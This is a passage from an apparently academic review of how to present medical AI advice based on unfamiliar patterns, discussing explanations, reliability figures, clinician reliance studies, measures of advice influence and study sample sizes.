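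Lang and colleagues intend the method for research and do not recommend it as a bedside tool. They did not test whether clinicians who saw the images made better decisions. The method is therefore best used before a system reaches clinicians, when experts have time to discuss each feature and researchers can test their suggestions.

Researchers can also use a model with an unfamiliar ability as a research tool. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* describes training networks to recognise sex from the retinas of patients with diabetic eye disease. The researchers mainly wanted to find out whether the disease looks different in men and women.

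### Teaching the pattern to people

Once researchers have confirmed a pattern, clinicians may be able to learn it. One attempt to teach experts something new from a model comes from chess. The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

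They represented an idea as a list of numbers, v, which describes a direction in AlphaZero's internal activity. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered and rejected. If z is its internal activity at a given move, then v has to satisfy

v · z(preferred line) ≥ v · z(rejected line)

at every move they compared. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, so the condition says that the idea is at least as present in the preferred line as in the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Of all the lists that meet the conditions, the researchers took the one whose absolute values add up to the least, which makes most of the numbers zero and keeps the idea simple.

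They then kept only the ideas that were both teachable and new. An idea counted as teachable if another AI program improved after training on positions that illustrated it, and as new if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

In one example, White's queen and rooks are close to an exposed black king, and most players would press the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This retreat looks wrong because it relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

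The grandmasters first tried to solve positions like this, then studied AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), reports that their scores rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. The study had only four players and no untaught group for comparison, so practice may account for some of the gain. Some players mentioned AlphaZero's move while thinking but chose another, which the researchers attribute to a preference for familiar strategies. Experts may therefore reject an unfamiliar answer even after thinking of it.

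Strong performance may depend on ideas that have no name yet. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human chess concepts in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. If medical models are similar, limiting them to named concepts could make them less accurate, and teaching clinicians new concepts would be worth more effort.

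There is some evidence that people can learn medical patterns from examples. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (2020), Hegdé asked people without medical training to detect signs of cancer in mammograms, giving them only the images and feedback on their answers. They learned to do this significantly better than chance. The result concerns lay people and certain cancers, so it does not show that experienced radiologists would adopt a sign that conflicts with their training.

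Unfamiliar patterns are also harder to check in medicine than in chess. Chess players have good reason to think AlphaZero's ideas are sound because it plays so well, and they can test a plan by playing it out. A doctor who learns a false sign may never find out that it is false. Teaching doctors an artefact could be worse than leaving it in a model, because they might keep using it after the hospital withdrew the system.

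It therefore makes sense to teach clinicians a pattern that has been confirmed, that they meet often, and that they can see or measure themselves. Ideally, the pattern becomes a marker they can use without the model. DNA fragment length might become one for Alzheimer's disease if larger studies confirm it.

### Showing evidence of reliability instead of reasons

Some patterns may never become visible to clinicians. For these, a system can show how often its advice has been right and leave out the reasons.

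The philosopher Alex John London defended this approach in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also used medical theories to justify treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. They can therefore have better grounds for believing that a treatment works than for believing any explanation of why it works. London thinks careful tests of a system's accuracy for a specific use should take priority over explanations.

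Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), but they start from the weakness of the explanations. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but the clinician has to guess what in that part mattered. People tend to assume it was whatever they would have looked for themselves. The researchers argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor about an individual decision, though they may help developers find faults. They recommend testing models thoroughly on different groups of patients.

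In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin agrees that such explanations are unreliable, but she concludes that people should use models they can read directly. She reasons that if a simple explanation matched a complex model perfectly, it could replace the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She argues that readable models are often just as accurate, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements, and that people can spot errors in them more easily.

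The asthma rule supports Rudin's argument, because a readable model exposed a problem that accuracy tests would have missed. But reading a model reveals its pattern without establishing that the pattern is real. London's demand for tests is more useful when nobody can interpret the pattern.

But the comparison with drugs has limits. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients, so reliability figures need regular updating. An accuracy figure also does not show whether acting on the advice helped patients, which researchers tried to find out in the trials of electrocardiogram alerts.

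Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between types of patient, so a system might show how well it has done on similar past cases. The main experiment on this is often hard to recognise from later accounts. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a paper for physicians, describes a study of 272 participants in which showing information about similar cases improved decisions, but showing overall accuracy did not. It adds that the information about similar cases was "especially valuable" when the AI was wrong but confident.

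In the original report, *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), members of the public in the United States predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. After ten practice cases, each participant judged 40 profiles and learned after every answer whether it was right. The AI was right for 32 of the 40.

The researchers estimated accuracy on similar cases by training a decision tree to predict when the main model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and for each person, the screen showed the share of their group that the main model had classified correctly.

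| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the model's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Showing accuracy on similar people therefore helped, but no more than showing an ordinary confidence score. Both groups did slightly better than the AI's 80%. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately instead of assigning people to it at random, so comparisons with that group are less reliable than those among the others.

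The claim about confident mistakes does not fit the original data. For four of the AI's eight mistakes, the figures on the screen were rightly low. People who saw similar-case accuracy had 45% lower odds of following these mistakes than people who saw only the prediction, and people who saw confidence scores had 39% lower odds. For the other four mistakes, the figures were misleadingly high, and the odds of following the AI were 1.9 times as high with similar-case accuracy and 2.8 times as high with confidence scores as with the prediction alone. Similar-case accuracy therefore made people more likely to follow the AI's confident mistakes. The effect was perhaps smaller than that of confidence scores, but Behzad and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

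People's reliance followed the figure on the screen, so that figure has to be accurate. The tree was right only 66% of the time when predicting whether the main model would be wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. It also learned from the main model's mistakes on its own training data, where the main model was 90% accurate, compared with 80% on new data. A medical system should calculate these figures from patients who were not in its training data.

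A presentation that gives the system's accuracy for similar patients should also show how uncertain that figure is. For example, if the system was right for 33 of 40 similar patients, its accuracy in that group was 82.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 91%.

For an unfamiliar pattern, it is probably most useful to define "similar" patients as those for whom the model relied on the same pattern. In the example with 1,000 patients, the AI was right for 80% of the unfamiliar cases if the pattern was real and 40% if it was an artefact, while the doctor was right for 50%. Over 50 such patients, the AI should get about 40 right if the pattern is real and about 20 if it is an artefact. The doctor would learn far more from that record than from the strangeness of the explanation.

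This works for most diagnoses, but not for choices such as a vasopressor dose, where nobody learns the right answer. It also needs enough past cases, so a new or rare pattern needs a study first. Good figures suit busy clinics because a doctor can read one number in a few seconds.

### Showing reasons for and against the advice

An explanation that argues only for the advice may persuade people whether or not the advice is right. Adding the case against the advice might make them think harder. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with 125 high school graduates in five groups of 25. Each person judged whether each of a language model's answers to eight difficult problems in mathematics, physics or chemistry was correct. Half the answers were wrong.

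| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

People who saw reasons both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. The researchers also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 40.9% when people saw both sides, 43.9% when they saw only reasons for the answer, and 47.3% when they saw no explanation.

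The paper's figures do not support its claim that giving reasons for and against an answer was the only format that genuinely helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was practically the same when people saw the full reasoning. With the summary, people also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with no explanation.

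The samples were also small, with roughly 100 judgments behind each percentage, and Palod and colleagues give no significance tests for these comparisons. A rough calculation that treats the judgments as independent suggests that showing both sides, compared with giving no explanation, could have lowered the share of wrong answers accepted by as much as 21 percentage points or raised it by as much as 7.

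The effect may also depend on expertise. When participants thought they might solve a problem given time, they judged 64.0% of answers correctly with both sides and 47.4% with no explanation. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 61.5% correctly with both sides and 80.0% with no explanation. The second comparison is based on few judgments. But clinicians often have relevant knowledge, so arguments against good advice might sometimes lead them to reject it.

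For an unfamiliar pattern, the screen should give arguments based on results that could have come out differently. An argument in favour might be that the pattern held at three other hospitals, and an argument against might be that it failed in patients with kidney disease. A language model asked to argue against the pattern could always write that it has no basis in medical knowledge, but that is true of every unfamiliar pattern, so it does not help the doctor tell real patterns from false ones. Researchers can write the arguments once, before the system goes into use, so that doctors need only read them.

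### Asking the clinician to decide first

Another way to prevent automatic acceptance is to hide the advice until the clinician has recorded a decision. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, this seemed to make some doctors less likely to defer to the advice but no more accurate.

In *To trust or to think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other ways of making lay participants think before accepting advice. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which could be a problem in a hospital where staff can ignore a system they dislike.

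Having clinicians decide before they see the model's output records their independent view, so disagreements with the system become visible. This helps most when the clinician has information the model lacks. When the model has found a sign that clinicians cannot see, their first decision cannot reflect it, and a doctor who has already committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it. Deciding first also takes extra time, so it suits slower decisions with serious consequences better than alerts that need an immediate response.

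### Labelling what is established and what is not

Most explanations mix familiar and unfamiliar reasons without distinguishing them. A system could mark each reason to show whether it rests on established medical knowledge. For the hypothetical woman with sepsis, the screen might say:

- Low blood pressure and rising lactate are established grounds for considering a vasopressor.
- Low blood urea nitrogen is not an established ground. The pattern predicted outcomes at two other hospitals, but no trial has tested treatment based on it.

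To make such labels, developers would first need a faithful explanation, since labeling a reason the model did not use would mislead. Clinicians and researchers would then compare each reason with guidelines and published studies, record the results of the checks on new patients, and update the labels as new evidence came in.

Lang and colleagues' panel similarly sorted features into known signs, likely artefacts and open questions, but it was advising researchers, not clinicians. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such labels improve clinicians' decisions.

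One argument for labels is that they can separate familiarity from evidence, which a single plausibility judgement confuses. A label such as "Not in the guidelines, but confirmed in 5,000 new patients" gives a doctor a reason to take an odd finding seriously. Doctors can also see from "Familiar, but not checked in this model" that a familiar explanation may not hold for the model.

Labelling reasons as "established" or "not established" might have little effect. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a high faithfulness score barely raised doctors' ratings of a model that seemed to look in the wrong place. Doctors might also read "not established" as "ignore this", even when the evidence is good, or check a reason less carefully because it is labelled "established".

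Sonna and Grastien's method could make the labels more informative. Developers could use it to check whether the established reasons alone guarantee the same advice, rather than requiring the model to depend on familiar symptoms. If they do, the unfamiliar pattern makes no difference to the advice for this patient, and the doctor can act on the established reasons. If they don't, the advice depends on the unfamiliar pattern, and the doctor should look at the evidence for that pattern. The method as they define it works with yes-or-no features, so applying it to a large model that analyzes scans would be much harder.

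### Matching the presentation to the situation

A hospital can combine the options, for example by teaching a confirmed pattern in advance, then showing a reliability figure and a label when the model uses it. The starting points suggested in the table are judgements based on the evidence above, not the results of a trial that compared the options.

| State of the pattern | Time available | Harm of a wrong decision | Suggested presentation |
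|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact, or unsafe to act on | Any | Any | Remove it by editing or retraining the model, then test the model again. |
| Not yet verified | Weeks or months, before clinical use | None while the advice stays out of care | Show generated images to an expert panel and sort the features into known signs, likely artefacts and open questions. |
| Not yet verified | Minutes | Low, such as an extra safe scan | Show the advice only within a study, with a label saying that the pattern is unverified. |
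| Not yet verified | Any | High | Withhold advice that depends on the pattern, and use a model based on established signs if a good one exists. |
| Verified | Seconds | Low | Show the advice with its accuracy on similar past patients. |
| Verified | Seconds | High | Teach the pattern in advance, and show the advice with its accuracy on similar past patients and the main known exception. |
| Verified | Minutes or longer | High | Ask the clinician to decide first, then show the advice, its record on similar patients, the evidence for and against the pattern, and labels for the reasons. |

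## Testing a design with clinicians

Clinicians' answers about whether a presentation was useful are a poor guide to what they will do, although asking them is the easiest way to test it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported more trust in an AI system followed its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they did. People who used the evidence behind the advice tended to report less trust, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Low ratings may therefore come from the people who use a system most carefully.

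### What eye tracking and simulation have shown

Eye tracking records where clinicians look, so it doesn't depend on what they say. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used it with 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, played by a mannequin, and chose doses of fluid and vasopressor. The doctor then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and could change the doses. Four of the six recommendations were safe and two were unsafe (extreme overdoses or underdoses). The screen also showed four explanations at once, including the five most important inputs and the predicted change in the patient's risk of death.

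The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe (p = 0.002). Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Their eyes rested on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, which was not a clear difference. Doctors' opinions of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

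The study was too small to show that unsafe advice makes no difference to how much doctors look at explanations. Nagendran's team calculated afterwards that it lacked the statistical power to detect a difference. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, consider such after-the-fact calculations uninformative because they add nothing to the p-value. The confidence intervals are more useful. If the two averages are treated as independent, the difference for each explanation could be anything from about 4 fewer fixations with unsafe advice to 42 more.

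Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret. For any one patient, the explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they could not help doctors tell safe advice from unsafe. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that a better experiment would have had six arms, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor explanation or no explanation.

The full experiment had 38 doctors, but the eye tracker worked for only half of them. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports what all 38 decided. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's main figure for unsafe recommendations, 92%, also includes cases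 in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. In one unsafe case per doctor, a researcher playing the nurse argued against the doctor's decision up to three times. Two junior doctors who had wanted to stop the treatment gave in.

These figures probably overstate how well doctors catch bad advice, because the unsafe doses were deliberately extreme. The researchers chose doses that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and specialists checked the scenarios. By that standard, a better treatment that departed far enough from usual practice would also have counted as unsafe, so we can learn little from the figures about how doctors respond to unfamiliar findings.

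### Measuring influence

When the decision is a number, such as a dose or a probability, researchers can measure the advice's influence by the weight of advice, the share of the distance from the first choice to the advice that the clinician moved. For a doctor who first chooses 100 ml/h of fluid, sees a recommendation of 300 and settles on 150, the influence is

(150 − 100) ÷ (300 − 100) = 0.25

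Studies typically find that people give advice an average weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer*, clinicians gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.44 and another clinician's advice a weight of 0.31.

Researchers should show the spread of scores as well as the average. An average of 0.25 could mean that every doctor moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, or that one in four adopted it completely and the rest ignored it.

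Researchers can't calculate influence when the advice equals the first choice, because the distance between them is zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of how people with schizophrenia take advice, excluded 2.33% of answers for this reason. When the two are close, a small change of mind can produce a very large score. Scores can also fall below 0 if someone moves away from the advice, or rise above 1 if they overshoot it. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) cut scores off at −1 and 1. Researchers should choose rules for these cases before they see the data.

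The same influence can also be harmless or dangerous, depending on the advice. If the recommendation in the example had been 1,000 ml/h, an influence of 0.25 would have moved the doctor from 100 to 325 ml/h. In the simulation, influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but doctors changed the vasopressor dose by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. A study of doses should report the change in dose alongside the influence.

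Influence also has to be reported separately for right and wrong advice. Suppose each doctor sees right advice for 16 patients and wrong advice for 4, and a new explanation raises average influence from 0.30 to 0.40. That could happen as follows:

| | Right advice (16) | Wrong advice (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| With the explanation | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

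The explanation did nothing for good advice and made bad advice six times as influential, but the average alone looks like a success.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 320 lay people predicted people's incomes or students' results with the help of a language model. Written explanations made participants follow the model's predictions more often but did not make participants more accurate, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions.

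An improvement in an overall score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a combined score for following right advice and overriding wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The paper warns against taking this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because they had about the same effect on how often people followed each.

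In diagnostic tasks, researchers can count how often clinicians switch to correct advice and how often they resist wrong advice. In Küper's study, 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were malignant, first alone and then with an AI system that was wrong about five of them. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the right answer in 10% of cases. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept it in 85.6%. The dermatologists mostly kept their first answers, so reporting only the second figure would make them seem better at spotting the AI's mistakes than they were.

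The 10% may understate how much the advice affected the dermatologists. They answered on a scale from 0 to 100, and Küper and colleagues counted anything from 41 to 60 as wrong. A dermatologist who went from 20 to 60 for a malignant lesion did not count as having switched, despite moving much closer to the right answer.

### A study that could answer the question

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately. Twenty used people without relevant expertise, and about seven simulated the AI. Han and colleagues tested doctors, but asked them to rate invented models. A better study would have clinicians make decisions about real cases with working models, and would vary only how familiar the explanation is.

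A test with clinicians needs a task for which researchers can find out the right answer, such as a diagnosis that a later scan confirmed. Three groups of clinicians would see the same patients and the same predictions. One group would also see a familiar explanation, another an unfamiliar one, and the third no explanation. Each clinician would judge some patients for whom the prediction is right and some for whom it is wrong.

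The familiar and unfamiliar explanations should both be faithful to the model. If the unfamiliar one were also unfaithful, researchers couldn't tell whether its unfamiliarity or its unfaithfulness had affected the clinicians. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes some studies in which incorrect explanations raised trust and others in which they lowered it.

Two explanations that give different main reasons for the same prediction can't both be faithful to one model, so researchers could use two models. One would rely only on signs that clinicians know, and the other mainly on an unfamiliar pattern that had been confirmed in new patients. They would then select patients for whom both models gave the same advice with similar confidence. For example, each clinician might see 16 patients for whom both models were right and 4 for whom both were wrong, so that both models are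 80% accurate in the study.

The wrong advice should come from mistakes the models actually made. If researchers reversed a correct prediction instead, the explanation would no longer describe how the model reached the advice shown. The main drawback of this design is that it leaves out patients for whom the models disagree, and an unfamiliar pattern may be most useful for them.

Before the experiment, a separate group of clinicians should rate how expected each explanation is, so researchers don't have to guess. The explanations should be similar in length and layout, and every group should receive the same information about accuracy. Otherwise, clinicians might prefer the familiar explanation because it is easier to read or seems better tested.

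Researchers should randomly assign each clinician to one group. Kayser and colleagues showed every participant all their versions, which takes fewer people. But an unfamiliar pattern becomes more familiar once a clinician has seen it, and that could affect their answers in later conditions. Clinicians should also record a decision before they see the advice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review. This may make them more reluctant to change their minds, but any such effect would apply to all three groups.

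The comparisons would then show different things for right and wrong advice:

| Result | If the advice is right | If the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians accept less advice with the unfamiliar explanation than with the familiar one | Unfamiliarity makes them reject good advice. | Unfamiliarity protects them from mistakes. |
| Clinicians accept less advice with the unfamiliar explanation than with the prediction alone | They would do better without the explanation. | The explanation helps them catch mistakes. |

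To test a remedy, researchers could add a group that sees the unfamiliar explanation along with, for example, the model's track record on similar patients. They should also test the same format with a model that relies on a known artefact, showing that model's true track record. A good format should make clinicians more likely to accept the confirmed pattern but no more likely to accept the artefact.

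### How many clinicians the study needs

Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a difference between 75% acceptance of right advice with a familiar explanation and 60% with an unfamiliar one. Naqvi and colleagues give the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it gives

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

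so about 150 independent decisions per condition. But decisions by the same clinician are not independent, because some clinicians accept advice more readily than others. The researchers therefore multiply by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (decisions per clinician − 1) × correlation within clinicians

With 16 decisions per clinician and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.1 = 2.5. The study then needs 150 × 2.5 = 375 decisions per condition, or about 24 clinicians.

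The answer depends heavily on the correlation. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations within groups of students lie between 0 and 0.20. If the correlation within clinicians falls in the same range, the study might need anything from 10 to 38 clinicians per condition:

| Correlation | Design effect | Clinicians per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
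| 0.05 | 1.75 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 24 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 38 |

Giving each clinician more patients only slightly reduces the number of clinicians needed. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the decisions per clinician to 32 lowers that number from 24 to 20.

A study of this size would be too small to measure the effect when the advice is wrong. Each clinician sees only four patients with wrong advice, so detecting the same difference in those cases requires 150 × 1.3 = 195 decisions, or 49 clinicians per group. Three groups would need 147 clinicians instead of 72. Giving wrong advice for more patients would reduce the number of clinicians needed, but it would also make the AI less accurate. Kayser's team chose 70% accuracy as a compromise.

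Testing whether an explanation affects clinicians' responses to right and wrong advice differently is harder still. To detect a difference of 15 percentage points between the two effects, the study needs about twice as many decisions of each kind, before allowing for the correlation.

These formulas also ignore differences between patients. If every clinician saw the same four cases in which the advice was wrong, the result might reflect something peculiar about those four patients, and recruiting more clinicians would not help. A better design draws each clinician's cases from a larger pool and uses a statistical model that allows for differences between clinicians and between patients. Kayser and colleagues used such a model, and chose their sample size by simulating the study with estimates from pilot studies and earlier work.

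Pilot studies help estimate how much clinicians vary and how many drop out. Naqvi's team warns against using them to estimate the effect size, because small studies give unstable estimates. Researchers should instead choose the smallest difference that would change what a hospital does.

### Signs that a presentation has failed

Researchers should decide in advance which results would make them abandon or change a presentation. The main warning signs are:

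- Clinicians accept more right advice and more wrong advice by similar amounts. The presentation has made the advice more persuasive but hasn't helped them judge it.
- Clinicians reject more right advice with the explanation than with the prediction alone, and don't reject more wrong advice. The explanation should go.
- Ratings improve but decisions don't, as with the written explanations in Kayser's experiment.
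- Clinicians accept advice based on a known artefact as readily as advice based on a confirmed pattern.
- Decisions take longer without becoming more accurate. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, the most persuasive explanations had this effect.

Accuracy doesn't always fall when the first sign appears. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time about a diagnosis with two possible answers, and a new presentation raises clinicians' acceptance of right advice from 60% to 75% and of wrong advice from 30% to 60%. Their overall accuracy rises from 62% to 68%, although they now accept twice as many of the AI's mistakes. Whether the new presentation is worthwhile depends on how much harm those mistakes do.

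A presentation can be harmful even if a study finds no statistically significant harm. In one comparison in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval included a drop of about 31% in the odds of overriding wrong advice. Researchers could instead set a limit on the increase in acceptance of wrong advice, such as 5 percentage points, and require the whole confidence interval to stay below it.

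### What only a trial with patients can show

Even a realistic simulation leaves out much of hospital work. In the one by Festor and colleagues, doctors had no time pressure and made one decision per patient, whereas real doctors care for several patients at once and adjust treatment as each one responds. An hour-long experiment also can't show whether clinicians stop checking advice after months of using a system, or whether they gradually learn an unfamiliar pattern.

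Better decisions in an experiment may not improve patients' health either. Festor's team cites an alert for sudden kidney injury that performed well on old patient records but worsened outcomes when hospitals used it.

For treatments such as vasopressors in sepsis, where the best dose is unknown, researchers can't sort the advice into right and wrong beforehand. But they can run a trial that compares average outcomes between groups of patients to find out whether an unfamiliar treatment policy that most doctors would reject is better.

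Such trials have to be very large. Detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 18% takes about 6,000 patients per group, by the same formula. Researchers would probably have to randomise whole wards, because a doctor who has learned a pattern from the system may also use it for patients in the control group. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01 within wards, the design effect is about 3, so the trial would need about 18,000 patients per group.

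A trial that compares the system with usual care tests the advice and its presentation together. Testing whether the presentation itself helps patients requires giving both groups the same advice from the same model and changing only the presentation.
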